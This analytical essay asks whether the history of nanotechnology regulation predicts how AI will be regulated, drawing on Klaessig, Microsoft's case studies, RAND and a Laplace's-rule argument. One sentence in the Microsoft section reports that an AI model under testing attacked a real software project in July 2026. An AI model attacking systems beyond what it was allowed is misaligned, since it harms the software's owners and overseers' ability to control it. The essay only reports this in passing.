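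OpenAI had lobbied too. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The final law did not classify such systems as high-risk. Lobbying may be one reason, but there were also sound arguments for regulating a hiring tool rather than the model underneath it.

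The case is strongest where officials use the size of the promised benefits to dismiss the risks. Trump, who can veto any federal bill, has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", and his administration resists international rules because it says they would hold back innovation. The evidence no more supports calling the risk a hoax than it supports a confident prediction of doom.

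## Whether the comparison carries over to AI

Asbestos contains no carbon, but it was a good guide to the dangers of long, stiff carbon nanotubes because the two share the shape that does the harm. Similarly, the history of nanotechnology helps predict what will happen to AI only if the two share the features that produced the outcome, and similar rhetoric from their promoters may not be one of those features.

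Nanotechnology rules mostly cost little, came late and relied on a crude measure of size. Regulators could fit the new materials into existing chemical laws. They had few toxicology results, the public was barely aware of the subject, and no disaster forced anyone to hurry. Anyone forecasting AI regulation has to check which of these conditions hold for AI.

### Seven features that could change the outcome

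"Artificial intelligence" is about as hard to define in law as "nanotechnology". Klaessig quotes an international standard under which AI performs functions "generally associated with human intelligence such as reasoning and learning". He points out that this overlaps with ordinary automation such as cruise control, which does a job that drivers used to do by watching the speedometer. *Good governance as a response to discontents* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) examined 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found varied definitions and complaints about how hard it was to write one. One expert panel thought it misguided to regulate AI in general, because AI "isn't any one thing". The two terms have even overlapped, since America's 2003 nanotechnology act listed "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the subjects whose social effects researchers should study.

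"Nanotechnology" and "AI" are both vague terms, and lawmakers who can't define what they are regulating tend to regulate something they can measure instead, which makes badly targeted rules more likely. The EU's training-compute threshold already has some of the faults of the 100-nanometre limit.

Existing regulators handled most nanotechnology products, though not smoothly. In 2008 Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, sensed "quite a bit of angst", even panic, in agencies that were expected to manage with their existing powers. He asked why the government was spending $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology if there was nothing new about it. Still, the EPA and the FDA had staff, legal authority and decades of practice, which helped keep special rules few and modest.

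Only some uses of AI have regulators like these. The FDA has cleared more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and road-safety agencies deal with self-driving cars. But no long-established agency was responsible for a model that can write both poems and the code for a cyberattack. Lawmakers have to create something new or leave a gap, so the possible outcomes range more widely than they did for nanotechnology, from much heavier rules to none at all.

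Public familiarity is probably the largest difference. In the early surveys, over half the respondents had heard nothing about nanotechnology, whereas more than a billion people now use AI. A strong public reaction is therefore more likely. It may also be better informed, because people who use a chatbot every day can compare it with what the company promised, although they learn little from everyday use about rare abilities such as hacking. Regular users would also resist a ban. Overall, familiarity makes further regulation more likely, but there is no clear reason to expect that regulation to be worse.

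Nanotechnology and AI also have different sources of funding. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* credits nanotechnology's survival partly to "capital patience". The federal programme, the NNI, spread its money over a quarter of a century, so useful research could continue while the excitement about tiny robots died down. AI's funding is mostly private. Five companies have committed more than $3 trillion, over 60 times what the NNI has received since 2001, though some of that spending has nothing to do with AI. The essay predicts a "violent repricing event" if people stop believing in AGI, but describes the established technology giants as more resilient than other investors.

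That forecast is about investors, but the source of the money affects regulation differently. A government that pays for research can attach safety conditions to its grants, as the United States did with early genetic engineering. It usually has to pass a law to impose conditions on a company that spends its own money. Private funding therefore increases the need for legislation, but it also pays for more lobbying against such laws.

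AI also changes faster. EPA's reporting rule came sixteen years after the NNI's first budget, and nanoscale zinc oxide changed little in that time. In fourteen months, AI models went from failing almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving almost all of them. Klaessig cites David Collingridge's dilemma about the social control of technology. While a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee the need to change it, and by the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. Rapid change makes badly timed rules more likely. A threshold designed for the models of 2023 soon covers ordinary ones, while a legislature that waits for certainty may regulate models that nobody uses any more.

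Tests can help lawmakers target regulation better, if they use the results. EPA's nanotube reviews, the best targeted of the American measures, covered a material that had harmed mice in toxicologists' tests. Nobody could run such tests on an assembler, because none existed. AI falls somewhere between the two, because researchers can check whether a model hacks software or exceeds its permissions, but not whether people would lose control of a system that nobody has built.

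Klaessig's account of chemical regulation suggests what officials might demand of AI. Some companies already submit computer predictions of whether a chemical is toxic. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has set five criteria for judging the models behind them:

- a defined effect to predict
- an unambiguous algorithm
- stated limits on where the model applies
- measures of how well it fits the data and predicts new cases
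- an explanation of the mechanism, if possible

Developers of general-purpose AI would struggle with the limits in particular, since they sell their models for almost any task.

The last feature is whether a company can drop the label, which the essay calls rebrandability. Television makers sell quantum-dot screens as "QLED" or "Triluminos" and leave out the word "nano". The essay connects this to separability, meaning that the picture used to promote nanotechnology had little to do with the science that worked. In 1989 two IBM researchers spelled the company's name in 35 xenon atoms, which took 22 hours at about four degrees above absolute zero. The vaccines and television screens came from chemistry instead. With AI, the essay argues, ChatGPT is both the famous demonstration and the product, and the field's name has contained its promise since 1956.

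The essay's own example of chess weakens this argument. People long considered chess a peak of intelligence, but few now call a chess program intelligent. After funding shrank in the late 1980s, many researchers also preferred to say that they worked on "machine learning" or "informatics" rather than AI. AI products can therefore lose the name, though OpenAI would find it harder to drop than the maker of a spam filter would.

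The label matters more to marketing than to law, because it hardly changes which products a rule covers. A cosmetics firm that removes "nano" from its advertisements must still print it in the European ingredients list, and a developer that renamed its model would still be above the compute threshold. Public anger does follow the label, as it did with Magic Nano, so a name that companies can't drop may prolong a backlash.

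Most of these differences make a strong reaction more likely for AI than it was for nanotechnology. Vague definitions and rapid change make the resulting rules more likely to be poorly targeted, but tests make such mistakes easier to avoid.

### Klaessig's ratings

Klaessig's 2021 comparison is the most systematic one published. He sketched a likely path for AI and rated it "like" or "unlike" the paths of biotechnology and nanotechnology on seven elements.

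| Element | AI and biotechnology | AI and nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Like | Like |
| Promissory claims | Unlike | Like |
| Sources of invention and history | Like | Unlike |
| Evaluation as a process or technique | Like | Unlike |
| Evaluation as products | Like | Like |
| Regulators' receptivity | Unlike | Unlike |
| Creation of new markets | Unlike | Like |

He argues that biotechnologists use biological means for biological ends, such as altering a gene to control a disease, so a regulator who studied biology can judge their claims. Promoters of nanotechnology and AI offer a tool from one field and promise results in many others, where neither they nor the regulator may know enough to say what is plausible. However, the government directed nanotechnology far more than it has directed AI.

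AI resembles nanotechnology on four of the seven elements and biotechnology on four, so counting them gives no reason to prefer nanotechnology as the precedent. Klaessig did not weight the elements, and the one that matters most here is regulators' receptivity, on which he found AI unlike both. He is also inconsistent in his conclusion, where he first writes that neither technology offers guidance on how people will evaluate AI as a process, then repeats the table's rating that AI is like biotechnology in this respect.

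The ratings are also a forecast, made the year before ChatGPT appeared and based mainly on driverless cars. A driverless car has a physical job and an insurer, and Klaessig's main open question was whether the owner, the manufacturer, the software company or the local garage would pay for a crash. That question is less useful for a model that anyone can use for almost anything. Still, he expected AI's regulatory framework to be diffuse and its regulators hard to identify in advance, which describes the United States in 2026 quite well.

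### What Microsoft and AI policy researchers took from nanotechnology

Dionne describes nanotechnology as a set of tools that many industries use for different purposes, including targeted drugs, catalysts, batteries and self-healing building materials. Microsoft published Dionne's case study in June 2025, along with seven others on fields such as aviation and medicines. The company conceded that no analogy fits AI perfectly, but thought nanoscience and genome editing offered useful insights because their risks, like AI's, vary widely with use.

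Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior director of public policy at Microsoft, said on the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the risk from nanoparticles differs between chemicals, consumer electronics, medicines and construction, so testers need to examine the use as well as the technology. She wants the same for AI, with tests of both the underlying model and the finished systems that companies build on it.

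The history of titanium dioxide supports her. The same particles are acceptable in sunscreen cream but not in a spray that people might inhale. The lesson only partly applies to AI, because a model can do harm before anyone has chosen a use for it. The model that attacked a real software project in July 2026 was still being tested, whereas nanotubes do no harm while sealed in a jar. Microsoft sells AI and has an obvious interest in flexible rules, but its advice to test at both levels would leave its own models open to scrutiny.

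Microsoft's experts also agreed that early choices about testing are hard to undo. Nanotechnology supports this view, since the EU kept its 100-nanometre limit in 2022 even though its own advisers had found no scientific basis for it.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) worried that AI policy researchers had split into two camps, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with more powerful future systems. They wanted the two to cooperate on practical measures without settling their deeper disagreements. As a warning, they gave one paragraph to the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley, which they thought left the public with a caricature of nanotechnology and wasted an opportunity to interest politicians in developing it responsibly.

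The paragraph does not mention inflated promises or costly rules, so it can't support the claim that hype leads to bad regulation. Its own point is also doubtful, because politicians were already interested when the quarrel appeared in print in December 2003. That same month, President Bush signed an act requiring research on nanotechnology's social and environmental effects.

Drexler was not trained as a chemist, and the two men disagreed about what was physically possible, while the camps in AI policy disagree largely about which problems deserve attention first. Stix and Maas compare this one failure with two successes, the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering and scientists' contribution to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They give no example of a divided field that still influenced policy, though nanotechnology may have been one.

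### Four other precedents and 43 papers on nuclear weapons

Nanotechnology is not among the precedents that policymakers cite most often. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. He then asked which features had made each approach work or fail: safety risks, military uses, the cost of entering the field, and whether there were physical objects that officials could control.

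The advice therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and what hardware it needs. If dangerous AI needs scarce hardware, governments can learn from controls on nuclear material. If AI poses little danger, they can leave most decisions to the industry, as they did with the internet. If anyone can build dangerous AI on an ordinary computer, controls may fail, as American export controls failed to stop the spread of free encryption software.

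One weakness in the comparison with nanotechnology is that AI models can be easier to copy than physical materials. A factory has to make and ship a nanomaterial, and an inspector can take a sample of it, even if measuring the particles is difficult. Anyone who has a copy of an openly released AI model can make another at almost no cost. Even a well-targeted rule on such models could therefore fail in a way that the nanomaterial rules never did.

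Vermeer's account of genetic engineering shows that even one technology can supply conflicting precedents. In the 1970s, scientists everywhere observed the pause on certain experiments. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of Chinese rules and despite years of international warnings. Vermeer concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them". This follows from his method, even if it sounds evasive, because different kinds of AI have different features.

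Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found three uses for the analogy that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some writers have adapted into the idea that rival states could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It provides warnings, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious politicians once considered equally bold ones. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive, since people who learn why nuclear inspections would not work for software can avoid proposing them.

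None of these uses amounts to a forecast. Hatz reports that researchers in the field acknowledge the problems of having a single case, a possibly biased historical record and no way to see what would have happened otherwise. Vermeer gives a good example of the last problem. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had them. Either Kennedy's forecast was inflated or the efforts to prevent it succeeded, and the number of countries cannot show which. It is similarly unclear whether the feared backlash against nanotechnology was never likely or was successfully prevented.

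The 43 works also draw on the same history, so they are not 43 independent pieces of evidence. Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so a study of the case that made none would have been left out.

### How much one case can prove

Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a rough idea of how far a single precedent should change anyone's mind. Suppose that some unknown share of heavily promoted technologies end up with costly and misdirected rules, and that every share from zero to 100% seems equally likely at first. If *s* out of *n* known cases ended that way, the probability that the next one will is

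(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

With no cases, this is 1/2. One case that confirms the warning raises it to 2/3, and one that contradicts the warning lowers it to 1/3.

These figures are calculated as if nanotechnology and AI were two random draws from the same collection, which gives nanotechnology too much weight when the two differ in so many ways. A simple correction is to count nanotechnology as only a fraction *w* of a case. The figure is then (1 + *w*) ÷ (2 + *w*) for a confirming case and 1 ÷ (2 + *w*) for a contradicting one. The table shows the results with nanotechnology counted as a full case and as a quarter of a case.

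| How nanotechnology is scored | Counted fully | Counted as a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the warning | 67% | 56% |
| Half confirms it | 50% | 50% |
| Contradicts it | 33% | 44% |

The weight of one quarter is only an illustration, since nobody can measure how alike two technologies are. But any plausible weight gives a modest result. Even at full weight, reaching 90% would take eight confirming cases with no exceptions.

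The effect is smaller still for someone who already knows some history. Suppose they have studied ten comparable technologies, five of which ended with costly and misdirected regulation. The rule gives a 6/12, or 50%, chance that the next one will too. Adding nanotechnology as a sixth bad outcome raises this to 7/13, or 54%. Officials who wrongly expected nanotechnology to repeat the public revolt against genetically modified crops were relying on that one precedent.

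The result depends more on how nanotechnology is scored than on the arithmetic. Nanotechnology mostly contradicts the warning that inflated claims bring heavy and misdirected burdens, because few of the burdens were heavy. It confirms the narrower warning that lawmakers will choose a poor proxy. It also confirms the warning that rules will arrive too late and require too little, though people who complain about hype seldom have that worry in mind. A reader who started at 50% and thinks the evidence is evenly mixed should stay at 50%.

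None of this tests causation, because the rule only counts how often one thing follows another. If existing chemical law explains the nanomaterial regulations better than inflated claims do, even a confirming score would be weak evidence of how inflated claims will affect AI.

### How people choose precedents

Laplace's rule also assumes that nobody picked the case for its outcome, but people who argue from history usually do. Suppose that only one technology in five ends up with costly and misdirected rules, and that an advocate can choose from ten technologies. The chance that at least one of the ten fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An opponent looking for an example of harmless or useful regulation is even more likely to find one. The fact that either of them has found a precedent is therefore almost no evidence about AI.

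Ulnicane and colleagues found AI policy documents that used the internet as a precedent to support their case. One, from the consultancy Accenture, cited it as proof that a basic technology "can serve everyone", which overlooks surveillance and the people who still lack internet access. Another compared AI with the commercial internet of the 1990s to recommend policies that favour growth. The documents disagreed on whether precedents were relevant. A White House report of 2016 said AI brought risks "as with most transformative technologies", while a European Parliament document of the same year rejected the internet and mobile phones even as a starting point.

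Policymakers had the same trouble choosing a precedent for nanotechnology when it was new. In 2003, participants in a workshop sponsored by the National Science Foundation warned that policymakers might respond to it "in terms of false analogies". McCray explains that the choice was so open because people first had to decide whether nanotechnology was a threat to the planet, a set of laboratory techniques, a hazardous kind of material or a new industry, and each answer suggested a different historical parallel and a different policy. The definition people chose therefore settled much of the policy argument before they cited a precedent.

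People are just as free to choose a comparison for AI. Someone who sees it as a weapon will think of nuclear treaties, and someone who sees it as ordinary software will think of the internet. Critics of AI hype now cite nanotechnology as a warning, while Maynard and Dudley, in The Conversation, cite it as a model to follow.

A fairer method would be to list technologies by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as every technology that received its own national research programme after 1950, and then look up what happened to each. Klaessig compared nanotechnology and biotechnology because a journal had asked what those two could teach about AI, and Vermeer chose cases that influential people were already citing. Both had sensible reasons, but neither choice can show how often inflated claims lead to bad rules.
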